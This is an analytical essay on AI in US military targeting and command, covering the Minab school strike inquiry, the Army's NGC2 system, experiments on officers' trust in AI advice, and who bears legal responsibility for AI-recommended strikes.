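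Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. His article appeared in March, four months before CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed the warnings. CNN's report supports the view that people were at fault, but it shifts much of the blame from analysts to their superiors.

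Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can process far more information and a simple internet search would have found the school. The Pentagon already had software that could compare satellite images and detect changes. But a human reviewer usually had to notice something odd and request the comparison, and a reviewer working from outdated information had little reason to do so. AI might well have prevented the strike if someone had set it to check every target automatically. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features "so they don't get them."

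If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning about Minab and people overrode it, which looks like the reverse of automation bias. It is not clear whether Maven displayed the alerts.

AI may still have contributed by speeding up planning. A staff that can plan strikes in minutes will quickly run out of checked targets and be tempted to use unchecked ones. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review intelligence on each target. O'Connor also mentions press reports of "over-reliance on AI". This explanation is plausible, but commanders had wanted a massive opening attack for their own reasons, and they might have ignored the alerts even with slower software.

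Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He has an obvious interest in defending the technology, but he also described a shortage of targeting staff that began long before the war. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and in 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Although the software can be run with only 20 people, they must still be able to recognize when a file looks wrong.

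### Congress and AI targeting

In July 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. The bill would require human oversight or approval for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon system and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

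The bill would probably not have prevented the strike on the school. Humans approved the strike, and the bad information came from a non-AI source. A commander who checked an AI suggestion against MIDB would have found the site listed there as a naval facility too. The second source's age and its independence from the first would matter more than whether it used AI.

On September 16, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was apparently the hearing announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but can't advance legislation. The Minab strike supports the witnesses' point, since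 a person can approve a target without a sound basis for judging it.

In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI targeting and its protections for civilians. Congress had still not received the military's findings on Minab.

### The inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out the third stage, a review of all the relevant intelligence, but as of early July nobody had asked it to. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace that stage and had to stay separate from agencies that might have played a role. This concern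 was reasonable, since the agency's own database was part of the problem.

CNN's sources suspected another motive. In 2025, a third-stage assessment by the same agency had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth and the White House were angry with the agency's leadership, and its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Other officers could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome assessment could harm their careers.

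Hegseth announced the independent investigation on March 13 and said a general from outside Central Command would lead it. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* describes it as probably an administrative inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, which can recommend discipline, but any sign of a crime should go to criminal investigators. The article lists questions the inquiry should answer, including why the error occurred and what precautions the military took. The list omits what the targeting software showed the people who approved the strike. Investigators would have to establish that to settle the dispute over AI.

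The general submitted findings in April. Central Command, whose own commanders had approved strikes, kept the report for further review and let only a handful of officers see what service members had said in interviews. The US official told CNN that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved many layers. After a strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what happened.

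Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers publicly demanded the Minab findings on July 13. In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections were on November 3, and O'Connor reported on November 26 that the Pentagon still had not released the findings.

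Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the Minab strike could not be "a blameless mistake", because the military has a legal duty to take all feasible precautions. Nine months after the strike, the military had not publicly disciplined anyone for it, whereas General McChrystal reprimanded four officers within months of the Uruzgan strike.

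## The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control

During a 2017 exercise at the Army's Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, a command post began messaging team leaders directly. A team leader is a junior sergeant in charge of about four soldiers, so a message from the brigade commander skips four leaders. Senior officers could see on a live map that somebody had stopped, and they wanted to know why. C4ISRNET's *Will new Army network tech lead to more — or less — micromanagement?* (2019) quotes one platoon leader complaining of echelons "that have no business pinging us". The platoon leader added that commanders saw only a dot and didn't always know what was happening to the soldiers it represented.

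Major General Doug Crissman, then head of the Army's Mission Command Center of Excellence, told C4ISRNET that "mission command is not the opposite of micromanagement" and that some situations need more control than others. Other officials said the Army couldn't field such equipment without also changing its doctrine or tactics. The current mission command manual came out two months later. Since then the Army has built Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which can show a brigade commander much more than dots on a map.

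### One data layer

The Army has long run separate command systems for artillery, logistics, airspace and other functions. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) puts the data from these systems in one shared layer and is meant to let "every echelon from Soldier to Corps" run applications and AI on it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

The system has four layers, which the Government Accountability Office describes in *Army Modernization* (2026). The transport layer consists of the radios and satellite links that carry data, and the infrastructure layer consists of computers and cloud storage. The data layer supplies common data and AI services to the fourth layer, the applications, which soldiers open on tablets and other screens. By July 2026, more than 40 applications were in a single interface built around Lattice, software from the defense company Anduril, according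 to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

When each function had its own system, a captain's equipment largely determined what the captain could see, as with the tracking terminals of 2003. With a common data layer, any screen can in principle show anything, so the captain's view depends much more on permissions and filters that someone sets. DefenseScoop reported that in an early 2025 trial, the Army wanted to run applications built for corps and division headquarters inside a tank or a Bradley infantry vehicle. That would give company commanders tools that only large staffs used to have.

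But higher headquarters will probably get most of the benefits first. Joe Welch, who oversees the program, said in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) that the data and applications that higher echelons need are easier to supply than the radios and small computers that lower ones need. AI also needs computing power, and Colonel Chris Anderson, the project manager for data and AI, said in Heininger's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (2025) that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story."

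I Corps was due to start receiving the full system in October 2026, beginning with software (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). That month its commander said the pace would depend on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). If a headquarters has the system well before its companies do, the general will be better informed but the captains won't, which in Aghion and Tirole's model shifts real authority upward.

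### From one howitzer to a division

On September 15, 2025, during the first of five exercises called Ivy Sting, the 4th Infantry Division used the new Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) software to fire a howitzer at Fort Carson, Colorado. Breaking Defense (2025) called this first use "admittedly narrow". Anduril said crews with the older equipment struggled with delays while soldiers using NGC2 fired "in seconds", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

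In the second exercise, that November, the division added AI that recognizes targets. Soldiers had spent a week training it on the wrecked vehicles they use for artillery practice. "Now it identifies that as a tank, which generates the fire mission," the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told Breaking Defense and other reporters. Heininger describes a further step in which the commander reviews the target and decides whether to order the fire mission. Both descriptions would be accurate if the software drafts the mission and a person approves it, but neither specifies that person's level of command.

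The 25th Infantry Division, based in Hawaii, tested a parallel version built by Lockheed Martin in a series of exercises called Lightning Surge. The third exercise, in May 2026, linked sensors, artillery and airspace managers in Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Philippines, according to DVIDS, a military news service. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, leaving Lockheed to help put Anduril's product into use.

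The 4th Infantry Division used the system at division scale the same May, in an exercise called Ivy Mass. Algorithms sorted the data from soldiers' devices and published it to the division artillery's map and firing software, so the division artillery could see targeting data from a soldier's tablet almost as soon as the soldier sent it. A fire support officer, who coordinates artillery for a unit, could send a mission to the guns and follow it to the end, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*.

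In July about 10,000 soldiers took the system to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, for a ten-day exercise against a live opposing force. Ellis said "the common visualization" of friendly troops and the suspected enemy was what really worked, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). Soldiers told DefenseScoop that they found the location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. They also said that connections failed fairly often, some applications lacked necessary data, and equipment overheated. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

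### What the Army measured

The Army mainly measured speed and whether the equipment worked. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division said Fort Irwin would help evaluate "how quickly data moves across the network" and whether this helped commanders synchronize their units (Lee, 2026, *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6*). The Army Test and Evaluation Command assessed an Ivy Sting exercise held in January and February 2026 and found progress in all four layers, though the exercise had not pushed the communications links to their limit.

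Brigadier General Antwan Dunmyer, a later head of the center that Crissman once ran, said in January 2026 that his biggest insight from watching both divisions was that staffs had become more confident (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*). More confident staffs may let captains make their own decisions, or may take over more of those decisions.

The published accounts don't record which echelon made decisions, how often superiors changed a subordinate's plan, or how often junior leaders waited for guidance. Photo captions describe two artillery soldiers at Fort Carson waiting for a fire mission from division headquarters in December 2025, and forward observers in Hawaii sending a mission themselves from an observation post in February 2026. Fire missions can evidently start at headquarters or in the field, but two captions can't show which is more common.

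The experiment at Fort Irwin was a good opportunity to find out whether Next Generation Command and Control changes how commanders behave. It allowed much more "free play" than earlier, strictly controlled experiments, and observers and assessors collected data throughout, according to *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026). General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, told reporters there that the system "is not a replacement for how we fight". That is true of the doctrine, but nobody has published evidence that commanders behave as they did before.

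Congress held back half of the 2026 funds for Next Generation Command and Control until the Army supplied more information on procurement, testing, integration and fielding, according to Defense Daily. The Government Accountability Office recommended a detailed fielding schedule and a lifetime cost estimate.

### Telling a machine the commander's intent

Supporters of AI in command argue that it can strengthen junior leaders. Jensen and Kwon imagine a company in 2028 whose captain sends a platoon to hold key terrain. Algorithms then assess the ground, the unit's readiness, doctrine and historical cases, and suggest where to set up an ambush and which enemy equipment matters most. The platoon leaders refine these suggestions and give their own orders, with a kind of help that usually comes from a staff.

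Jensen and Kwon suggest that a soldier could explain the commander's intent to a machine, such as a swarm of drones. The soldier would state the objective, its wider purpose, and any limits and preferences. The software would then return an estimate of the mission's chance of success, given the unit's current readiness.

For this to work, the soldier and the machine need common reference points. Officers who have studied the same battles and rehearsed together can understand a short order because each knows what the other takes for granted. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to build a "living inventory" of these reference points by recording decisions made in exercises and classrooms. Soldiers would also learn how AI uses data and how an enemy can manipulate it.

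The inventory would also affect authority. If it contains mostly solutions that senior instructors approved, the software may steer a lieutenant toward them. The Army could reduce this risk by including successful decisions that departed from the expected answer. Jensen and Kwon also want soldiers to be able to reprogram systems near the front as the enemy adapts, which would leave some of the configuration to the troops doing the fighting.

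### Condensation and distillation

Matei and Reed begin with information overload, citing research that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. A company commander has no large staff to handle the excess. An article from the Modern War Institute lists what could reach one captain's map, including video from small drones, satellite images, reports on enemy transmissions and chat rooms for neighboring units.

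Matei and Reed propose two steps. One of them, condensation, turns raw reports and video into organized data. Image-recognition software labels roads, waterways and buildings. One kind of database stores links between people, places and events, which can expose a hidden enemy network. Another matches material by meaning, so a search for damaged bridges might also find a drone pilot's note about a fallen span.

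Distillation then reduces this data to what a particular commander needs. In a French-designed process that Matei and Reed use as an example, the commander first names the three to five questions most likely to affect decisions. The software breaks each question into parts. A fixed rule can trigger an alert about a damaged bridge, while people and software work together on harder questions, such as whether the enemy is changing posture. Staff check the alerts for accuracy and adjust the thresholds.

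The software can also rank possible plans, which Matei and Reed call "options, not directives". It can summarize reports too, so a battalion commander who would have received 40 updates about collapsed bridges instead gets one message that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommended alternative.

The software's alerts help a captain make decisions if they are based on the captain's own questions. If the division sets the questions, the captain mostly learns about what interests the general, and may never see the report that would have justified a different plan.

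Matei and Reed would limit what junior units see while giving higher headquarters "the full depth of the battlespace". They acknowledge that this view could tempt senior commanders to "hover over every tactical decision". Their main remedy is careful integration, but nothing in the design stops a general from intervening in a company's fight. Snodgrass's proposal addresses that temptation more directly by showing senior officers less detail by default.

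They would also measure the results by time-stamping each step from detection to action and tracking how often commanders adopt the software's advice. In one simulation by West Point students, decision aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 11 minutes to 7.7. These measures wouldn't show a shift in authority either, but recording the rank and echelon of whoever took each step could, with very little extra work.

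### Control from above, and lost skills

Critics worry that senior commanders will use all this data to intervene too often. In the U.S. Army's collection of papers on AI and mission command, Major Salvatore Corrado (2025) argues that senior leaders feel compelled to step in when a subordinate they are watching departs even slightly from expectations, and that subordinates then lose the habit of deciding for themselves. Captain Esther Yoon (2021) also argues that connecting everything to a central operations center spreads responsibility across a large staff, which makes individuals afraid to take risks.

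A second worry is that junior leaders will approve AI-written plans instead of making their own. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* predicts that they will tend to follow the software's advice under time pressure, and warns that models built on past data may narrow the options people consider. It also expects that armies accustomed to delegating will use AI to empower subordinates rather than watch them. One reason to doubt this is that in 2017 an Army brigade commander trained in mission command still messaged a soldier about why he had stopped.

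The third concern is skill. Garicano's theory predicts that people learn less when asking for help becomes easier, and asking an AI to draft a plan is very easy. Some soldiers at Fort Irwin kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets. They could do this because they had trained on older methods, but a lieutenant who has only used NGC2 may not know how.

Jensen and Kwon propose that leaders practice constantly against simulated enemies, which would give lieutenants many more decisions to make than field exercises alone can. But the training is partly meant to help leaders trust the software's output, so it could also deepen their dependence on it. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick McLaughlin (2025), in the Army's collection, recommends introducing chaos into training. The Test and Evaluation Command plans to test NGC2 with poor or missing connections, though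 its published plans cover the equipment rather than how well officers command without it. The trials have been too short to show whether skills are fading.

### One recommendation, two routes

Suppose NGC2 recommends a strike on the truck from the opening example, which may leave in four minutes. The captain again has the right to approve the strike. The two cases below differ only in who receives the recommendation first.

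| | Captain first | Division staff first |
|---|---|---|
| First check | The captain asks the nearest platoon what it can see | The staff compares the truck with other targets and intelligence |
| Likely advantage | The captain knows that a patrol with a dead radio is near the truck | The staff knows that a drone is following the truck to find its ammunition store |
| Choice of method | The captain can use the battery or the company's mortars, or wait | The staff assigns the battery |
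| What the other side receives | Notice of a mission that the division can cancel | A prepared strike for the captain to confirm |
| Time left by then | About two minutes | About one minute |

The captain gives the final approval in both cases, so the orders on paper are the same. But a captain who hears first decides whether to strike at all. When the division goes first, a general's staff has already prepared the strike and the captain has a minute to find a reason to stop it, so most captains would probably confirm it.

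Whichever side acts first may lack a decisive fact that the other has. The captain might destroy the truck before it leads the drone to the ammunition, or the division might kill the patrol. A good design would send each side the other's information along with the recommendation, but people need time to read it.

When staff can't check every recommendation, the software's default setting determines what happens to the rest. Suppose a division has 40 companies, each generating two recommendations an hour. Four staff officers who spend five minutes on each can check 48 of the 80. If the remaining 32 expire, nobody strikes those targets. If they pass to the companies, captains decide 40 percent of the cases, though with less time. If the software approves them automatically, whoever set the confidence threshold has largely decided them. Nothing published suggests that NGC2 approves strikes automatically,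 but a commander who approves a long list with one tap would produce much the same result.

### Who controls the settings

Access rights began as a security problem. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote, "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorized user could potentially open all the data and applications, regardless of clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what users did. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anduril called this account an outdated snapshot and said the problems had been addressed.

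Fixing the problem also meant deciding who should see which data, which affects command as well as secrecy. A rule that lets users open only data from their own unit and those below it would keep a captain from seeing the neighboring company, while the general could still watch both. Ukrainian companies gained much of their independence from being able to see their neighbors. Without logs, nobody can show later that a general was watching or that a captain never received a warning.

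Alert settings determine who learns of something in time to act. A captain may have permission to see a report and still miss it because the alert went only to division. The Army is working out which AI tools each echelon needs, from corps down to company and below, so it is effectively making many of the choices about who gets alerted.

Several groups share control of the settings. Ellis's division trained its own target-recognition models, and Welch wants soldiers to be able to adjust models near the front. Commanders also got vendors to replace a login that made troops type long passwords in combat gloves. But in April 2026 the Army opened a central data operations center, where "master data brokers" choose authoritative sources and route information to units, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026). The center is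 also meant to manage the Army's AI models. This relieves divisions of work they may not want, but it also reduces their control over what their commanders see.

Automatic security rules can also take a tool away. During recent testing, monitoring software quarantined an oddly behaving application while investigators checked whether it had been hacked. The precaution is sensible, but a captain who relied on that application would have to manage without it or ask headquarters for help.

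The Army could test the effect of these settings at its next large exercise. It could send half of the recommendations to companies first and half to the division staff first, then record who changed or approved each one and how often each group was right about the target. Assessors could check those judgments because the opposing force knows where its vehicles were.

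## Experiments on how officers use intent and machine advice

Mission command relies on captains making roughly the decisions their commanders would want when a plan fails. If they usually do, a general with a live map has less reason to call them. Lawrence Shattuck, an Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, tested whether they do in four active-duty battalions and described the results in *Military Review* in 2000. The study involved no software, so it shows how well captains follow their commanders' intent without machine advice.

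### How often captains matched their commander's intent

Shattuck gave each battalion commander a brigade's order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The battalion commander and staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. The battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back, far longer than they would usually get in combat.

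An investigator then wrote two reports of unexpected events for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their tasks but could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described the responses they expected from the captains. The captains, who thought they were practicing how to write orders, then gave their own answers, and the battalion commander compared these with the expected responses.

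Sixteen captains each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these, or 53 percent, matched their intent. Shattuck considered this too generous. In three cases, the captain had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by luck. In three others, the captain's answer differed substantially from the battalion commander's, but the commander accepted it because the captain was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the match rate falls to 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

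The lower figure is arguably too strict, since a captain who pursues the commander's purpose by a different method has followed mission command. Removing only the three lucky answers leaves 14 of 32, or 44 percent. With so few decisions, the true rate could plausibly be between about 30 and 60 percent.

The captains had worked for their battalion commanders for one week to 21 months, and those who had served longer did not clearly do better. Captains who matched the intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the written intent and planned to coordinate with neighboring units. The others generally didn't refer to the intent. Some kept to their assigned task even when events nearby threatened the whole operation, and a few waited for more information before acting. A captain and a battalion commander sometimes disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay"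 meant.

A shared map helps a captain find friendly and enemy forces, but it doesn't settle what "delay" means. Shattuck's study measured agreement, and nobody played out the battle to see whose decision would have worked better. A senior commander could still use the results to justify supervising captains closely.

The senior commanders were partly at fault. Shattuck quotes a brigade commander whose long written intent mostly told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked for clarification, the brigade commander replied briefly that another unit could not get through unless this battalion did its job. Shattuck thought the short answer stated the intent more clearly. He suggested filming commanders and captains separately as they reasoned aloud about surprise reports, then having them watch the recordings together.

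### Cadets and wrong advice

With a decision aid, the captain has a recommendation to accept or reject as well as an intent to interpret. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested how future officers handle such advice. They compared 236 West Point cadets, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. That survey found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident.

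Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from an adviser, which the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

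Kahn and colleagues recorded automation bias when participants switched to an incorrect AI recommendation, and algorithm aversion when they rejected a correct one. The table's comparisons of how participants used the advice cover only the five easier rounds, in which they could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's recommendation.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
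| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds compared | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds compared | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The cadets were better at the task, but the adjusted estimate controls for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. The true difference may be larger, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often.

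Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The academy also selects its students, and AI tools became much more common between the two surveys.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But the cadets received AI advice in about 44 percent of the 1,180 easier rounds, or roughly 520, and the published comparison contains 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected good advice. The true rate of rejecting correct advice could be much lower than 44 percent, so the finding that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice may not hold.

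### The effect of an official assurance

The cadets changed 6.5 percent of their answers after AI advice and 6.1 percent after human advice. They responded more to how the adviser's testing was described, changing 8.5 percent of their answers when told it had been extensive and 4.6 percent when told it was still under way. The young people in the public sample barely responded to the description of testing.

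Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and testing is a good reason to trust a tool outside the experiment. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned right and wrong answers at random, so the advisers described as tested were no more accurate. The assurance of testing alone nearly doubled the cadets' willingness to change their minds. Officials who certify a decision aid could therefore influence many decisions they never see.

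CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends that units using decision aids be certified regularly and share performance data with analysts. It also recommends that people involved in lethal operations pass examinations before they operate these systems. These checks would give a captain better reason to believe that a tool works. They would also make it more important for certifiers to test the tool under conditions like the captain's, including jamming and decoys.

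### Trust among senior officers and cadets

Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed more senior officers in an October 2023 experiment, reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023). His participants attended the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the military's future generals and admirals. Each officer read a description of a military AI. The descriptions varied in whether the AI was used for tactical or strategic decisions and whether humans or machines supervised it. A baseline group read a version that specified neither.

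The officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine supervision. Their trust was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group, compared with 10.5 percent lower for strategic AI under human supervision. But they most supported tactical AI under machine supervision, and they supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this type "minotaur warfare" because the machine acts as the head and soldiers as the body.

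These officers wanted people to stay in control at high headquarters, where many of them will work. They were more willing to support machine control of fighting at the front, where captains and lieutenants would have to work under it. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether these officers would impose such a system on their subordinates.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a second experiment from that month, in which officers at the same colleges rated nine imaginary uses of AI in a large war. Each description combined nine randomly chosen features. On a trust scale from zero to one, the highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, which is more than one step on the five-point scale the officers used. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared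 with partial human control, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount compared with no regulation.

The article is about strategic decisions, but its scenario described only a "new AI-enabled military technology", which might carry out strikes or relay messages. The results are therefore clearer evidence of which systems senior officers might welcome than of whether they would reject a particular recommendation.

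Lushenko found only limited differences by rank within this senior group. In November 2023, he gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that the cadets trusted AI more than nearly 100 senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially those that contributed most to the mission.

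This gives some reason to expect junior officers to defer to AI more than senior officers do. However, the article doesn't give the size of the difference, and a cadet has much less experience than a captain. The West Point results also show that stated trust is a poor guide to behavior. The cadets expressed slightly more trust in AI than the public did but followed wrong advice much less often, and stated trust did not significantly predict who would follow it. To find out whether junior officers defer more, researchers would have to give lieutenants and colonels the same task with the same wrong advice.

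### Plans in less than a minute

The US Air Force has tested AI on a harder job, producing possible plans, or courses of action, for air battles. The Air Force team responsible for modernizing battle management leads the trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), with help from human performance researchers. In the first trial, in April 2025, software developers and military operators spent two weeks building prototypes in Las Vegas, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

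The second trial compared software with human-only teams. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the teams did (Henley, 2025, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour (Air Force Test Center, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). The Air Force said the tools' accuracy was on par with human performance. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

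In the third trial, in September 2025, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 percent of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force planned more trials for 2026.

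The gap is large, but the comparison gives the software an advantage. The 97 percent comes from the best of several tools, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't typically cover such a complex scenario. Henley's account doesn't give the number of operators or plans, or explain how the judges decided which plans were viable.

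The published figures also compare people with software, so they don't show how often an officer using the tool would approve one of its bad plans. People who produce viable plans only half the time may still be good at recognizing a bad one, but the figures don't cover that. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was skeptical at first but came to see some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her account suggests she expected to correct the plans before using them.

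### Whether speed leaves time to disagree

Faster planning can give a captain more time to object. If the truck from the opening example will leave in four minutes, a staff that needs 19 minutes to plan will miss it, but one that gets a plan in one minute leaves the captain three minutes to question the plan. The captain loses that time if superiors use the faster software to demand more strikes.

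The second trial shows how much checking officers could face. An officer who spent a minute on each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours to review what one company's tool had produced in an hour. If 70 percent were valid, the other 1,800 would not work. An officer does not need 300 answers to one problem, and would probably look only at the few the software ranked highest.

Bad plans can also be hard to spot. A general quoted in Breaking Defense (2025) said a human would still have to make sure AI-generated plans were viable. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives an example of the subtle errors he had in mind, in which the software chose the wrong sensor for the weather. A sensor specialist would probably notice this, but a captain working alone might not. The organizers saw no AI hallucinations in the third trial. But they added weather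 effects such as airfield closures by hand instead of building them fully into the simulation, so the trial was a weak test for weather-related mistakes.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that people under time pressure can't easily verify such recommendations independently. This is plausible, but the West Point experiment can't measure the effect of time pressure because the researchers varied the time limit together with how much of the aircraft participants could see. A better test would give officers the same recommendation with ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes to respond, and record how often they caught a mistake.

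### When a superior backs the advice

The cadets in the West Point experiment knew whether their adviser was human and how much testing it had supposedly undergone, but not whether a colonel agreed with it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a superior's support makes advice harder to reject. It suggests that such support might, since even a general assurance about testing from an unnamed source changed some answers.

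In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that senior officers have learned to support capabilities they don't trust because military leaders present AI as essential to staying ahead of an adversary. If colonels go along with tools they distrust, captains may find it even harder to reject a recommendation that a colonel has endorsed.

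Following the colonel could also be sensible if the colonel knows more. To test whether captains are deferring to rank instead, researchers could have the colonel and another captain each endorse wrong recommendations as often as right ones, then compare how often captains follow each of them. If captains followed the colonel more often even after learning that the colonel was no more accurate, rank would be the likely reason.

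Superiors can also influence decisions through procedures, such as the 20-second checks in Gaza that Israeli officers described. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying the effect of such procedures with teams in a laboratory.

They also want similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers. Their experiment could not detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no warning.

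None of these experiments showed two ranks the same recommendation. Researchers could do this by adding a decision aid to Shattuck's method. A captain and a battalion commander would respond separately to the same surprise report, sometimes with the same AI recommendation and sometimes without one. Some captains would know that the battalion commander could see the recommendation. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a military targeting aid. Using such a replica would make the test more realistic than asking officers to identify aircraft from their shapes.

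If the captain and the battalion commander agreed with each other more often when they saw the software's recommendation, the software might have helped the captain understand the commander's intent, or both officers might just have copied the recommendation. Including wrong recommendations would help distinguish these explanations, because officers who were thinking for themselves would often reject them, while officers who were copying would make the same mistakes.

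## Who answers for an action that AI recommended

If a captain adopts a wrong AI recommendation and the strike kills civilians, several bodies of rules apply at once, and they can lead to different conclusions. A strike can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime. An officer who committed no crime can still lose their career over the strike, and the state may owe compensation even if no court could convict anyone.

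### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the general rule on precautions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

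"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so people with more time and power must do more to meet the duty. A captain with four minutes may only be able to question a nearby platoon, while a general with four months can have a whole database rechecked. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can extend all the way up the chain of command.

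The American military reads the duty more narrowly. Its Law of War Manual requires those who choose targets to act in good faith on the information available at the time, and says a mistake is not by itself a failure to take precautions. Since 2023 it has also required them to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information indicates otherwise. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a good-faith belief helps only if it was also reasonable.

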